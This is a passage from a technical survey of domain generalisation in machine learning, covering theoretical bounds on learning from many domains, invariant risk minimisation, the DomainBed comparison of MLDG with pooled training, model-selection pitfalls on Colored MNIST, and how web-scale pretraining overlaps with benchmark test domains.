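Whether training includes a domain like C depends on how common such domains are and how many domains are sampled. If feature 3 flips independently in 5% of domains, an engineer with two training domains will miss the flip about 90% of the time, and one with 60 will miss it about 5% of the time. More examples per domain don't help, because every example from A has the signs $(1, 1, 1)$.

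Like Baxter's and Blanchard's guarantees, this calculation assumes that training and test domains are drawn independently from the same distribution over domains, $\mu$. If feature 3 never flips under $\mu$ but does flip where people use the model, no number of draws from $\mu$ will reveal the flip.

Gouk, Bohdal and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of General Purpose Domain Generalisation Methods*, work out what the assumption buys. They draw $n$ domains from $\mu$ and $m$ examples from each. They also assume *covariate shift*: the relation between input and correct label is the same in every domain, and only the mix of inputs changes. (The three-feature problem qualifies, since $y$ always equals feature 1.) The quantity of interest is the average error of a model $f$ over new domains,

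$$L_\mu(f) = \mathbb{E}_{P \sim \mu}\big[L_P(f)\big].$$

With high probability, and for typical classes of model, it obeys a bound of the form

$$L_\mu(f) \;\le\; \text{training error of } f \;+\; O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{mn}}\right) + O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\right).$$

The term with $mn$ accounts for overfitting to the particular examples, and the term with $n$ alone accounts for overfitting to the particular domains. Both terms also grow with the flexibility of the model class, which Gouk and colleagues measure by how well the class can fit random labels. The bound holds for every model in the class at once, so it applies whichever algorithm picked the model.

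The table leaves out the constants and shows how the two terms respond to different ways of collecting data.

| Domains | Examples per domain | $1/\sqrt{mn}$ | $1/\sqrt{n}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2,500 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 250,000 | 0.001 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 400 | 25 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

The first row describes a dataset roughly the size of PACS. Collecting a hundred times as much data from the same four domains barely changes the sum, but keeping the total at 10,000 examples and drawing them from 400 domains reduces it by almost 90%.

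Gouk and colleagues show that no better proof can remove the term with $n$ alone. They use an extreme case in which every domain consists of a single point. All $m$ examples from such a domain are copies of one another, so $n$ domains supply $n$ distinct examples, however large $m$ is. Learning from $n$ domains is then the same as ordinary learning from $n$ examples, so its error can't shrink any faster.

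They conclude that the number of examples a model needs in ordinary learning is a rough guide to the number of domains it needs to generalise to unseen ones. In the worst case, a network that needs thousands of examples to learn a task would need thousands of domains. Networks trained on three PACS domains do far better on the fourth than this suggests, so real domains must have much more in common than domains in the worst case.

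### What the bounds say about pooled training

Gouk and colleagues also prove a limit on all possible algorithms. An algorithm's *excess error* is the amount by which its average error on new domains exceeds that of the best model in the class. For any algorithm, the excess error on its worst covariate-shift problem shrinks no faster than $1/\sqrt{mn} + 1/\sqrt{n}$. Pooled training achieves that rate on every covariate-shift problem, so no general-purpose algorithm can guarantee a faster one.

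This result concerns rates on the hardest problems, and a domain that consists of one repeated point is not typical. An algorithm may still beat pooled training on the problems people care about if it exploits something those problems share. Gouk and colleagues addressed part of this objection by repeating the analysis for two narrower settings in which domains have to resemble one another. Pooled training still had the best possible rate in both.

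In one of these settings, more examples can replace more domains. Suppose every kind of example occurs in every domain, and no kind is more than $\rho$ times as common in one domain as in another. For instance, two hospitals might see the same diseases in different proportions. Under this condition, the excess error of pooled training is at most a term that shrinks with $mn$, plus $(\rho - 1)$ times the training error. If $\rho = 3$ and the training error is 2%, the second term is 4%. If the model fits its training data perfectly, the second term is zero, and a large sample from a single domain is enough. Domains of photographs and sketches don't meet the condition, because the sketch domain contains no photographs.

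In the other setting, any two domains are at most a distance $\sigma$ apart, where distance reflects how differently any model in the class could perform on them. The excess error is then at most $\sigma$ plus a term that shrinks as $mn$ grows. Choosing the class well can make $\sigma$ small. For example, if every model in the class ignores rotation by construction, digits at different angles are practically the same domain. The whole class must have this property before training starts. Selecting models that happen to ignore rotation on the training data doesn't give the same guarantee.

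The conclusion that pooled training is hard to beat also depends on averaging error over domains. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (Dwork, Hu and Shao, 2025) gives an example with two models. One has an error of 0.3 on every domain, while the other makes no errors on half of the domains and does no better than guessing, with an error of 0.5, on the rest. Pooled training chooses the second because its average error is only 0.25, but the first would be the better choice for a diagnostic model that has to work in every hospital.

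### The domain shattering dimension

Dwork and colleagues want a model that does acceptably on nearly all domains. Their motivating example is medical research at a few well-funded hospitals, whose results should also serve patients in places that took no part. They fix an acceptable error $\tau$, such as 0.3, and a margin $\alpha$, such as 0.1. They assume that some candidate model has an error comfortably below $\tau - \alpha$ on every domain, but assume nothing else about how the domains are related. They then ask how many training domains the learner needs.

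Their answer depends on how freely the candidates can succeed on some domains while failing on others. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be the set of candidate models and $\text{err}_D(h)$ the error of model $h$ on domain $D$. A set $S$ of domains is *shattered* if, for every subset $E$ of $S$, some candidate $h_E$ satisfies

$$\text{err}_D(h_E) < \tau - \alpha \ \text{ for every } D \text{ in } E, \qquad \text{err}_D(h_E) > \tau \ \text{ for every other } D \text{ in } S.$$

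This means that for any subset of $S$, some candidate does well on every domain in the subset and badly on the rest of $S$. The *domain shattering dimension* is the size of the largest shattered set. If it is large, a candidate's success on the training domains is weak evidence that it will succeed on the next one.

For example, suppose the candidates for the three features are "copy feature 1", "copy feature 2" and "copy feature 3", with $\tau = 0.3$ and $\alpha = 0.1$. Feature 2 fails in B, feature 3 fails in C, and feature 1 never fails. The set containing only B is shattered, since copying feature 1 succeeds there and copying feature 2 fails. The set of B and C is not shattered, since that would require a candidate that fails on both, and there is none. The dimension is therefore 1.

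Adding a fourth candidate, "give the opposite of feature 1", supplies the missing case and raises the dimension to 2. Four candidates can't give a higher dimension, because shattering three domains takes eight. In general, shattering $d$ domains takes $2^d$ candidates, so a set of a thousand models has a dimension of at most 9.

The main theorem concerns a learner that picks the candidate whose worst error on any training domain is smallest. If the dimension is $d$, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$ the share of new domains on which this candidate's error exceeds $\tau$ is at most

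$$O\!\left(\frac{d \log^2 n + \log(1/\delta)}{n}\right).$$

The number of examples per domain doesn't appear in the theorem, but each domain needs enough of them to measure every candidate's error accurately. Dwork and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do much better, although this lower bound applies to a slightly stricter error threshold and may require adding a few artificial domains to the family.

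The older *VC dimension* measures how flexibly a class of models can label single examples. It is the largest number of inputs to which the class can assign every possible combination of labels, and it determines how many examples ordinary learning needs. Dwork and colleagues show that a class of VC dimension $v$ has a domain shattering dimension of at most $O(v \log(1/\alpha))$, and that some classes reach this bound. So any class that can learn from finitely many examples can also learn from finitely many domains. Far fewer domains are often enough, and if all the domains are similar enough, the domain shattering dimension is at most 1.

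*Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization* (Tsibulsky, Nevo and Shalit, 2025) has a result that seems to contradict this. It studies models that may answer with a set of labels, such as two possible diagnoses. A model passes on a domain if, for each label, its sets include that label in a large enough share of the cases where that label is correct. For linear models with two or more input features and no restriction on the domains, the corresponding dimension is infinite, and no finite number of training domains gives a uniform guarantee. The margin largely explains the difference. Here a model fails on a domain if it misses the threshold by any amount, which corresponds to $\alpha = 0$, and the bound of Dwork and colleagues also grows without limit as $\alpha$ approaches zero.

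Tsibulsky and colleagues show that a finite number of domains is enough if the domains are restricted. They assume that the inputs for each label follow a normal distribution whose shape is the same in every domain, while its centre and scale may vary. The number of domains needed then grows in proportion to the number of input features. So a guarantee requires either tolerating near misses or knowing something about how domains can differ.

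### Looking for what stays the same

Arjovsky and colleagues proposed *invariant risk minimisation* (IRM) in 2019 as a way to use such knowledge to remove spurious features. They call domains environments, and they look for a representation of the data for which the same classifier is optimal in every environment. They reason that a relation that holds under many conditions is more likely to be causal.

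In the three-feature problem, IRM can reject feature 2 because the best way to use it in A is the opposite of the best way in B. Feature 3 behaves the same way in both, so IRM has no basis for rejecting it. IRM therefore needs variation in the training domains as much as MLDG does.

Having several spurious features makes the problem harder, because each can vary while some combination of them stays constant. Suppose two features are noisy copies of the label, with the same amount of noise in every environment. In environment 1, feature $u$ averages $3y$ and feature $v$ averages $y$. In environment 2, $u$ averages $y$ and $v$ averages $3y$. Both features shift, but $u + v$ averages $4y$ in both environments, so IRM would treat it as a stable and useful predictor. A third environment, where $u$ averages $2y$ and $v$ averages $-y$, shows that it isn't stable, because $u + v$ averages only $y$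 there. No other combination of the two features is equally predictive in all three environments.

The same counting argument applies to $k$ such features. A combination that looks stable across $E$ environments must satisfy $E$ linear equations in its $k$ weights. A solution always exists if $E$ is no larger than $k$ and the environments differ in independent ways, so ruling out every deceptive combination takes at least $k + 1$ environments. An image network may have hundreds of features that respond to style, while PACS provides three training environments.

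This count is for one simple linear model, and real features could be easier or harder to separate. But Gouk and colleagues, citing Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski among others, report that methods based on IRM are more fragile under real distribution shifts than simplified causal diagrams had suggested.

### Test domains from somewhere else

Without any assumption about the test domain, no method can guarantee low error on it. Albuquerque, Monteiro and colleagues (2019) explain in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Distribution Matching* that for any fixed model, one can define a distribution on which it has a high error. For an image classifier, this could be a collection of the pictures it gets wrong. Such results are called *no-free-lunch* theorems.

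A no-free-lunch argument rules out success on every conceivable domain. It leaves open success on the domains that actually occur, so the useful question is how far a test domain can be from the training domains before the guarantees lose their value. Albuquerque and colleagues answer it with mixtures. A mixture of photographs and cartoons is a dataset with, say, 70% of one and 30% of the other. Under covariate shift, the error on a new domain $U$ is at most

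$$\sum_i \pi_i L_i + \epsilon + \gamma,$$

where the $\pi_i$ are the proportions of the mixture closest to $U$, $L_i$ is the model's error on training domain $i$, $\epsilon$ is the largest distance between two training domains, and $\gamma$ is the distance from $U$ to that closest mixture. Distance here depends on how well classifiers of a given type can tell two domains apart. Training can reduce $L_i$ and $\epsilon$, but $\gamma$ depends on the new domain, and nobody can measure it without data from there.

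This makes the distinction between a new domain of a familiar kind and a new kind of shift more exact, but doesn't match it perfectly. A mixture of digits rotated by 15 and 30 degrees contains no digit rotated by 20 degrees, so even a new angle may lie outside all the mixtures when measured on raw pixels. It comes close to them only in a representation that changes little with rotation, which the model has to learn from its training angles or have built in. Blurred digits may still be far from the mixtures in that representation.

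Liu (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, studies what happens when training and test tasks come from different distributions and the model gets some examples of each new task. When examples are independent draws from a training distribution $\tau$ and a test distribution $\nu$, the gap between training and test error is at most

$$\sqrt{2\sigma^2 D(\tau \,\|\, \nu)}$$

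plus two terms for what the learner takes from its particular tasks and examples. Here $\sigma$ reflects how widely the loss varies, and $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. More tasks and more examples can shrink the other two terms, but the mismatch term contains neither number. For instance, suppose half of the test examples are of a sort that never occurs in training. Then $D = \log 2$, and for a loss between 0 and 1 the mismatch term can be as large as 0.59, even with unlimited training data. The real gap may be smaller, since this is only an upper bound.

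An engineer who knows nothing about the test distribution can still choose what to train on. A model generally can't learn to be right on every input without seeing every input with its answer, so Loukas, Martinkus and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizing to any diverse distribution*, aim only for low error on every test distribution that is spread widely enough over a known range of inputs. If training always reaches the same average error on whatever distribution the engineer uses, the guarantee over all these test distributions is strongest when the training inputs are spread uniformly over the range.

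The guarantee weakens quickly as the test distribution gets narrower, because a narrower distribution can put much more of its weight on the inputs the classifier gets wrong. If a classifier has a 1% error under uniform coverage, the formula that Loukas and colleagues derive limits its error to about 30% on any distribution as spread out as one that covers half of the range evenly.

For rotated digits, this favours training on angles spread evenly around the circle rather than on five angles between 0 and 60 degrees. Uniform coverage is less clearly defined for photographs, since nearly all possible arrangements of pixels look like noise. Loukas and colleagues also point out that the theorem leaves out the learner's *inductive bias*, its tendency to arrive at some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. In practice, that bias determines much of what a network does on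 inputs unlike its training data.

### Whether a second level helps

Bergman's scheme adds a level. If practice with languages doesn't prepare a model for a new medium, the model should practise on several media too. This makes a new kind of shift a familiar kind, but the argument about single-point domains applies again. Suppose there are $k$ kinds of shift, and all the domains within each kind are identical. The trainer then has $k$ distinct things to learn from, however many domains and examples each kind contains. In the worst case, the error includes a term that shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{k}$, where $k = 3$ if the kinds are text, games and images.

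A second level of learning can still fix particular failures. Suppose an engineer has hundreds of problems like the one with three features, and in each of them feature 1 is an object's shape and feature 3 is its colour. Shape stays predictive in every domain, but colour eventually stops being predictive. Meta-learning could then find that $(1, 0, 0)$ is a better starting point for the weights than $(0, 0, 0)$. On a new problem with only domains A and B, the loss is zero from the start, so training doesn't change the weights, and the model works in C even though colour never failed in A or B.

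That success depends on the new problem resembling the earlier ones. If the task is to tell ripe tomatoes from unripe ones, colour may be the reliable feature and shape the accidental one. When shape flips, the model that starts from $(1, 0, 0)$ gets every answer wrong, while the model that starts from zero is reduced to guessing. The second level therefore replaces an assumption about how domains are drawn with one about how problems are drawn. This can help if problems resemble one another more than domains do, but the trainer has fewer problems than domains with which to check that.

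Training on extra kinds of shift can also be unhelpful. Liu analyses a learner that trains on a broad set of tasks and then faces only a narrow part of it. Adding training tasks largely unrelated to that part can worsen the bound on the learner's performance, because the total number of tasks grows while the number of relevant ones stays the same. A worse bound doesn't prove worse performance, but this result doesn't support the hope that more variety always helps.

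Another response is to invent the missing domains. Li, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Finite Data*, ask a language model for plausible settings in which an object might appear, and have an image generator produce pictures of them. This replaces the true distribution over domains $\mu$ with a substitute, $\mu'$, from which they can draw as many domains as they like. The terms for the number of domains and examples can then become as small as they want, but the bound gains a new term,

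$$\epsilon = \sup_f \big|L_{\mu'}(f) - L_\mu(f)\big|,$$

the largest difference between any model's error under the substitute and its error under the real thing. Drawing more invented domains doesn't reduce it, and Li, Ren and colleagues assume rather than show that it is small.

Adding these pictures to the training data raised average accuracy on four standard image datasets by 2.9 points over pooled training, so they were a useful substitute there. But the generator had almost certainly already learned from photographs, drawings and cartoons, so the invented domains brought in knowledge of the test domains' style from outside the training set. The gain therefore doesn't show that the system can generalise to a style that no part of it was trained on.

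### The conditions

Training on many distribution shifts should improve performance on a new one under the following conditions.

1. The new domain comes from the same distribution over domains as the training domains, or is close to a mixture of them in the model's own representation.
2. Any feature that fails in the new domain also failed in some training domain, or the model relies on enough other features to outvote it.
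3. The training domains are numerous compared with the flexibility of the class of models. More examples can make up for missing domains only if every sort of example occurs in every domain, or if the domains hardly differ as far as the models are concerned.
4. Each training domain has enough examples to show how well a model does there.
5. Some single model in the class does well on all the domains, including the new one.
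6. If nobody knows where the model will be used, the training data cover the plausible range of inputs evenly.
7. If a special algorithm is to beat pooled training, it has a different goal, such as a low error on the worst domain, or it uses correct information about how domains differ.

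## Image recognition: whether rewarding held-out performance beats pooled training

By 2020, researchers had published more than thirty algorithms for domain generalisation, including MLDG, which gained two or three points on PACS. It was hard to tell whether any of them worked, because teams used different networks, different splits of the pictures and different ways of choosing *hyperparameters*, the settings an engineer fixes before training, such as the learning rate. Some teams didn't say how they had chosen these settings, and may have used the test domain to do it. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) therefore compared nine methods under identical conditions, using a program called DomainBed.

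### The DomainBed comparison

The nine methods included pooled training, MLDG and IRM. Of the other six, four push the network to extract similar features from every domain, one gives more weight to domains with larger errors, and one trains on blends of images from different domains. For each of seven datasets, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz hid each domain in turn, trained on the rest and measured accuracy on the hidden one. They tried 20 random choices of hyperparameters for each method and test domain. They ran the whole study three times with fresh random choices, training 45,900 networks in total.

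They also compared rules for picking one of the 20 candidates. One scores candidates on spare pictures from the training domains. Another, leave-one-domain-out selection, scores them on training domains left out of training. The table gives percentage accuracy on the hidden domains under both rules.

| Dataset | What differs between domains | Domains | Pooled, spare pictures | MLDG, spare pictures | Pooled, held-out domains | MLDG, held-out domains |
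|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | link between colour and label | 3 | 52.0 | 51.6 | 34.2 | 36.9 |
| Rotated MNIST | angle of the digit | 6 | 98.0 | 98.0 | 98.0 | 98.0 |
| VLCS | source of the photographs | 4 | 77.4 | 77.1 | 76.8 | 77.1 |
| PACS | style of picture | 4 | 85.7 | 84.8 | 83.3 | 82.4 |
| Office-Home | style of picture | 4 | 67.5 | 68.2 | 67.3 | 67.6 |
| Terra Incognita | location of a wildlife camera | 4 | 47.2 | 46.1 | 46.2 | 45.8 |
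| DomainNet | style of picture | 6 | 41.2 | 41.8 | 40.8 | 42.1 |
| Average | | | 67.0 | 66.8 | 63.8 | 64.2 |

MLDG finished 0.2 points behind pooled training under one model-selection rule and 0.4 points ahead under the other. None of the eight alternatives beat pooled training by more than a point on average under either rule. Most of these tests used new domains of a familiar kind, such as another angle, camera or style, and practice with shifts should help most with these.

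Pooled training also beat the best earlier results that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had found for four of the datasets. On PACS it reached 85.7%, against 84.5% for the previous best. They attribute this to a larger network (ResNet-50), careful choice of hyperparameters and *data augmentation*, which means training on randomly altered copies of the pictures. The copies were randomly cropped, flipped and recoloured, and one in ten was grey. A network that sees the same horse in many colours learns to rely less on colour, so augmentation is a form of training on artificial shifts. Every method used the same augmentation, except on the two digit datasets, where none was used. On the other datasets, MLDG therefore had to improve on a baseline that was already trained on some artificial shifts.

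Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz claim only that beating pooled training on these datasets proved difficult. Still, their experiment removes most of the support for MLDG's original advantage, which disappeared once both methods had the same network and the same amount of tuning.

### Why held-out domains picked worse models

Leave-one-domain-out selection, although it rewards generalisation, found worse models than selection on held-out images from the training domains. Accuracy fell from 67.0% to 63.8% for pooled training and from 66.8% to 64.2% for MLDG.

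Most of the loss comes from Colored MNIST. Without that dataset, pooled training averages 69.5% and MLDG 69.3% when models are selected on spare pictures, and 68.7% and 68.8% when they are selected on held-out domains. Colored MNIST also accounts for most of MLDG's small lead when models are selected on held-out domains.

Colored MNIST is a set of coloured handwritten digits that a classifier has to sort into two classes. Colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in one domain and 80% in another. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) explains that this relationship is reversed in the last domain, where colour points to the wrong label 90% of the time. Shape gives the right label 75% of the time in every domain, because the designers deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the digits.

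Suppose the 90% domain is the final test. That leaves the 80% domain and the reversed one, and leave-one-domain-out selection trains each trial network on just one of them. Within either domain, colour predicts the label better than shape does, and nothing in the data shows that colour is unreliable. The network learns to rely on colour and gets only 10% or 20% right on the other domain. A network that learned nothing would get 50% by guessing, so the procedure gives higher scores to hyperparameters under which training fails.

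Selecting on spare pictures works better here because the candidates train on both domains. Colour predicts the label poorly in the combined data, so the candidates that use shape score highest. When the reversed domain is the test domain, both rules favour candidates that use colour, and the chosen model gets about 10%. If this explanation is right, accuracy on the three test domains should be about 50%, 50% and 10% with held-out selection (37% on average), and 75%, 75% and 10% with spare pictures (53% on average). The measured averages were 34.2% and 52.0%.

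With only two training domains, leaving one out changes the problem, because the final model can learn from the contrast between the domains but the trial models, each trained on a single domain, cannot. With five training angles in Rotated MNIST, held-out selection did not reduce performance. With three training domains, the reduction varied, from 0.2 points on Office-Home to 2.4 on PACS for pooled training.

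Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also let each method choose its hyperparameters using images from the test domain, which they call an oracle and don't consider a valid benchmark. This raised the accuracy of pooled training to 68.9% and of MLDG to 69.1%, so a better selection rule could add about two points, more than any of the algorithms added. On Colored MNIST, it raised IRM to 70.2%, compared with 58.5% for pooled training. IRM could evidently find better solutions there, but neither legitimate selection rule picked them.

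A held-out domain can be good for selecting models if the spurious feature they might rely on is unreliable there. Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, predicted deaths in hospital from intensive-care records, training on three regions of the United States and testing on the South. In one experiment they added a spurious feature, a copy of the outcome that was wrong for 0%, 10% and 20% of patients in the three training regions and for 90% in the South. They selected models on a separate group of hospitals, where the feature was wrong half the time and so carried no information.

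Zhang and colleagues measured performance by AUROC, where guessing scores 0.5 and ranking patients perfectly by risk scores 1. When they selected models using patients set aside from the training regions, pooled training scored 0.305 and MLDG 0.350, both worse than guessing. Selecting on the separate hospitals instead raised the scores to 0.678 and 0.690. A model without the false clue scored about 0.87. The improvement is large, but they had designed the selection data to lie between the training and test data, which requires knowing in advance what will go wrong.

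They found no such benefit on real chest X-rays. They trained on two American collections, used a third for selection, and tested on a collection from outside the United States. In a task with eight diagnoses, pooled training scored 0.845 when selected on the third collection and 0.862 when selected on spare images. MLDG scored 0.803 when selected on spare images. It had only two training domains, so it could practise generalising only from each one to the other.

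### What the benchmarks can detect

Methods can train on only three domains at a time in PACS and five in DomainNet. Since the number of domains limits what any method can learn about domains, a tie on these datasets is weak evidence about training on hundreds of shifts. The shifts may also be too similar. According to *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), a later benchmark, NICO++, showed that earlier datasets covered only a narrow range of shifts. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz themselves doubted that some of the tasks were realistic, because anyone who wanted to classify cartoons could collect and label a few.

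*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) addressed the second complaint with datasets whose domains arise in real use, such as hospitals and wildlife camera sites. It now has ten datasets. Koh and colleagues tested IRM and CORAL, which makes features similar across domains. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary, neither method improved on pooled training on any dataset, and both were more than ten points less accurate on tumour detection. These methods don't reward held-out performance, so the result isn't direct evidence about MLDG. But Fish, which is close to MLDG, also did worse than pooled training on the wildlife pictures, even though they came from hundreds of camera locations.

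Averages over domains can also hide failures on some of them, as with Dwork and colleagues' example of a model that only guesses on half of the domains. Hwang, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Better Evaluation of Out-of-Domain Generalization*, propose a score that punishes such failures. If $R_n$ is the error on domain $n$ when it is held out, and there are $N$ domains, the score is

$$\max_n R_n + \frac{1}{N-2}\Big(\max_n R_n - \min_n R_n\Big),$$

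and lower is better. The first part is the worst error, and the second adds a penalty for uneven performance, which shrinks as the number of domains grows.

The choice of score can reverse a ranking. On VLCS, pooled training in DomainBed averaged 77.4%, while an earlier method by Albuquerque and colleagues averaged 75.9%. But on the hardest domain for each, the earlier method got 67.6% and pooled training only 63.3%. The new score comes to about 46 for the earlier method and 54 for pooled training, so the earlier method wins. (The published figures come from different experimental set-ups, so this doesn't settle which method is better.)

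Hwang and colleagues also built variants of Colored MNIST with enough domains to measure the true worst-case error. Pooled training had a much higher worst-case error than the best algorithm, although the two looked about equal on average. The data contained a planted spurious feature, so the finding may not carry over to photographs. But it shows that algorithms with tied average accuracy, as in DomainBed, can still differ in worst-case error.

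A benchmark can favour the wrong solution. Hwang and colleagues describe three domains in which colour agrees with the label 90%, 85% and 80% of the time, while shape agrees with it 75% of the time. A model that relies on colour beats one that relies on shape in every domain, and therefore on both average and worst-case performance. Rewarding held-out performance on these domains would also favour colour. The failure becomes visible only when the benchmark includes a domain where colour misleads. Even then, results depend on the other training domains. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* reports that baselines did much better on the reversed domain of Colored MNIST when their training data included a similar reversed domain.

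Even on benchmarks that break the spurious feature, the special algorithms have not done better than pooled training. In *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested text classifiers on data from two sources. In training, the label was about four times as common in one source as in the other, and in the test they reversed the imbalance. The classifiers had seen both sources, but the link between source and label had never varied in training, so the reversal was a new kind of shift. Averaged over three datasets, accuracy on the worst combination of source and label was 0.57 for pooled training and 0.56 for Fish. They did not test MLDG.

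Discarding training examples until the label was equally common in both sources raised the figure to 0.65, the best result. This method relies on the correct knowledge that the source of the text is spurious. Fish also used the source labels, but only to search for updates that suited both sources.

### How strong the baseline has become

In *ERM++*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2023) showed that pooled training could be a good deal more accurate than DomainBed's version of it. They kept the plain objective but changed how they trained the network. They trained for longer, until accuracy on pictures they had set aside stopped improving, and then trained again with those pictures included. They started from better pretrained weights. They also averaged the network's weights during training, which tends to keep the final network closer to its starting point.

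On five of the DomainBed datasets, with the same ResNet-50 design, these changes raised pooled training's average accuracy from 64.2% to 68.9%, compared with 63.6% for MLDG. Weight averaging mattered most, since the average fell to 65.9% without it. The comparison with MLDG is uneven because nobody applied the same changes to MLDG, which might have gained as much from them. But the 4.7-point gain from ordinary tuning is much larger than any difference between MLDG and pooled training in DomainBed. When Teterwak and colleagues added two more elaborate methods to their recipe, one at a time, each raised the average by only about half a point.

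Newer meta-learning results need to be compared with this baseline. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (Yeom, Chae and colleagues, 2026) presents RC-ALIGN, which keeps MLDG's basic plan but adds a loss to the inner step. This loss pulls the features of each image towards the average features of the same class in other domains. The method also blends examples during training.

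RC-ALIGN averaged 73.0% over PACS, VLCS, Office-Home and Terra Incognita, compared with 69.2% for MLDG and 68.9% for pooled training. Yeom and colleagues call this the state of the art, but their table omits ERM++, which averages 73.4% on the same four datasets, partly because it uses better starting weights. With the standard weights, ERM++ averages 72.3%, so RC-ALIGN may lead by 0.7 points on equal terms. The two figures come from separate studies, and a difference that small could be chance.

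Their ablation on VLCS also shows where the gain comes from.

| Version | Average accuracy | Worst domain |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 77.5% | 64.3% |
| MLDG | 77.2% | 65.2% |
| Pooled training with the extra loss | 79.6% | 66.9% |
| Extra loss and held-out test | 80.2% | 67.4% |
| Full RC-ALIGN, with blending | 81.0% | 68.5% |

The extra loss adds 2.1 points to pooled training without meta-learning. Testing the trial copy on a held-out domain adds another 0.6, and blending adds 0.8. MLDG does 0.9 points better on the worst domain, which fits the idea that averages understate its value, but this is a small difference on one dataset, and the table gives no margins of error. On this evidence, rewarding held-out performance may help a little, and most of the improvement over MLDG has other causes.

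### Pretraining data that already contain the test domain

Nearly all of these experiments start from a pretrained network, and the rule that the test domain must be unseen applies only to later training. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) points out that the usual definition of the task doesn't address pretrained weights. Even the older experiments had this problem, because they used networks pretrained on ImageNet, which is mostly photographs. When photographs are the hidden domain of PACS, the network has already trained on over a million of them. Pooled training in DomainBed got 97.8% on photographs, against 78% to 88% on the other three domains.

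Pretraining on pictures from the web extends the problem to sketches and cartoons. OpenAI trained CLIP to match pictures with captions, using 400 million examples. CLIP can then classify a picture without further training by picking the class name that fits it best. Teterwak and colleagues report that it gets 96.1% on PACS this way, without having trained on any of the dataset's domains as such. Their own best ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on three of the four domains, gets 89.8%.

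To see how far the web data overlap with the tests, they searched LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million captioned pictures of the sort used to train such models. They took 200 random pictures from each test dataset, found the closest match to each, and checked the pairs by eye. They found duplicates for about 9% of the PACS pictures, 8% of the Office-Home pictures and 7.5% of the DomainNet pictures. They found none for Terra Incognita, a set of satellite images or a set of tissue slides. CLIP without further training does badly on these same three datasets, scoring 23.1% on Terra Incognita's wildlife pictures, 19.7% on the satellite images and 55.3% on the slides. The slide task is only to say whether there is a tumour, so guessing would score about 50%.

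Duplicates are only part of the overlap. A model that has never seen a particular sketch of a dog may still have trained on thousands of other sketches. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues set out to measure the effect of this broader overlap (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024). They started from a version of LAION that had about 200 million pictures after near-duplicates were removed. They labelled 19,000 LAION pictures by hand as natural images, *renditions* (mainly sketches, paintings and graphics) or ambiguous, and used some of them to train classifiers to sort the rest.

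At least 7.9% of those pictures, or 16 million, were renditions, compared with at least 0.4% in ImageNet. Some of the same researchers had earlier removed training pictures very similar to the test images and found that CLIP still did well, which seemed to show that it could generalise. But the new classifiers found that at least 6.4% of the remaining pictures, about 12 million, were renditions.

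Mayilvahanan and colleagues then trained CLIP on 57 million images that their classifier had marked as natural. On renditions, it did much worse than CLIP trained on the mixed web data. They conclude that much of CLIP's apparent robustness to changes of style comes from training on those styles, and that web-scale training creates an "illusion" of generalising to new domains. Some transfer from natural images to renditions remained.

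Web pretraining also improves accuracy in ways that overlap with the test images doesn't obviously explain. Teterwak and colleagues replaced their ResNet-50 with a larger network pretrained by DINOv2, a method that learns from 142 million pictures without labels, and then trained it on the usual domains. Accuracy rose from 89.4% to 95.9% on tissue slides from an unseen hospital, and from 48.1% to 54.8% on the satellite images. They had found no duplicates of either set of images in LAION. The new network also had a different design, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the pretraining data.

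A high score on PACS may now reflect how little a network has forgotten from pretraining. CLIP's network scores 96.1% on a PACS domain without training on the other three, but 83.4% after ordinary pooled training on them. With the gentler training recipe of ERM++, it scores 96.2%. A meta-learning method could therefore beat 83.4% just by changing the pretrained weights less. A better test of whether it had learned to generalise would use tissue slides, satellite images, or a network pretrained on data that excludes the test domain.

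## Whether robustness to one kind of shift carries over to another

DomainBed's datasets mostly test new domains similar in kind to those in training. Artificial distortions make it easier to test a new kind of shift, because an experimenter can apply the same blur or noise to any picture and knows which distortions the network has trained on.

### Training on every distortion but one

In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) ran such a test with two kinds of noise. Salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white. Uniform noise adds a random amount, within fixed limits, to every pixel of a grey, low-contrast version of the picture. The two look much alike to a person. The networks had to sort pictures into 16 categories, such as dog, car and chair, so guessing would be right 6.25% of the time.

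Networks trained on a single distortion consistently beat people on that distortion. On other distortions they gained little, and sometimes did worse than a network trained only on ordinary pictures. For example, networks trained on salt-and-pepper noise scored close to chance on uniform noise, and training on uniform noise was no more help with salt-and-pepper noise.

Geirhos and colleagues then trained two networks, each on every type of picture but one, leaving out uniform noise for one and salt-and-pepper noise for the other. Both networks reached high accuracy on all eight types they had trained on, including blurred, rotated and low-contrast pictures and the other kind of noise. On the missing noise they scored between 11% and 14%, whereas a network trained on it scored above 70%.

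This is a very clear failure to transfer, but it covers only two left-out distortions, both of them noise, which was especially hard for the networks. Each training picture also had only one type of distortion, so a network could learn to handle the eight types separately. People did much better than networks on most of the distortions, although they had never seen many of them in that exact form. Better generalisation is therefore possible, even if years of looking through rain and snow gave people some relevant practice.

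### Measuring how alike two distortions are

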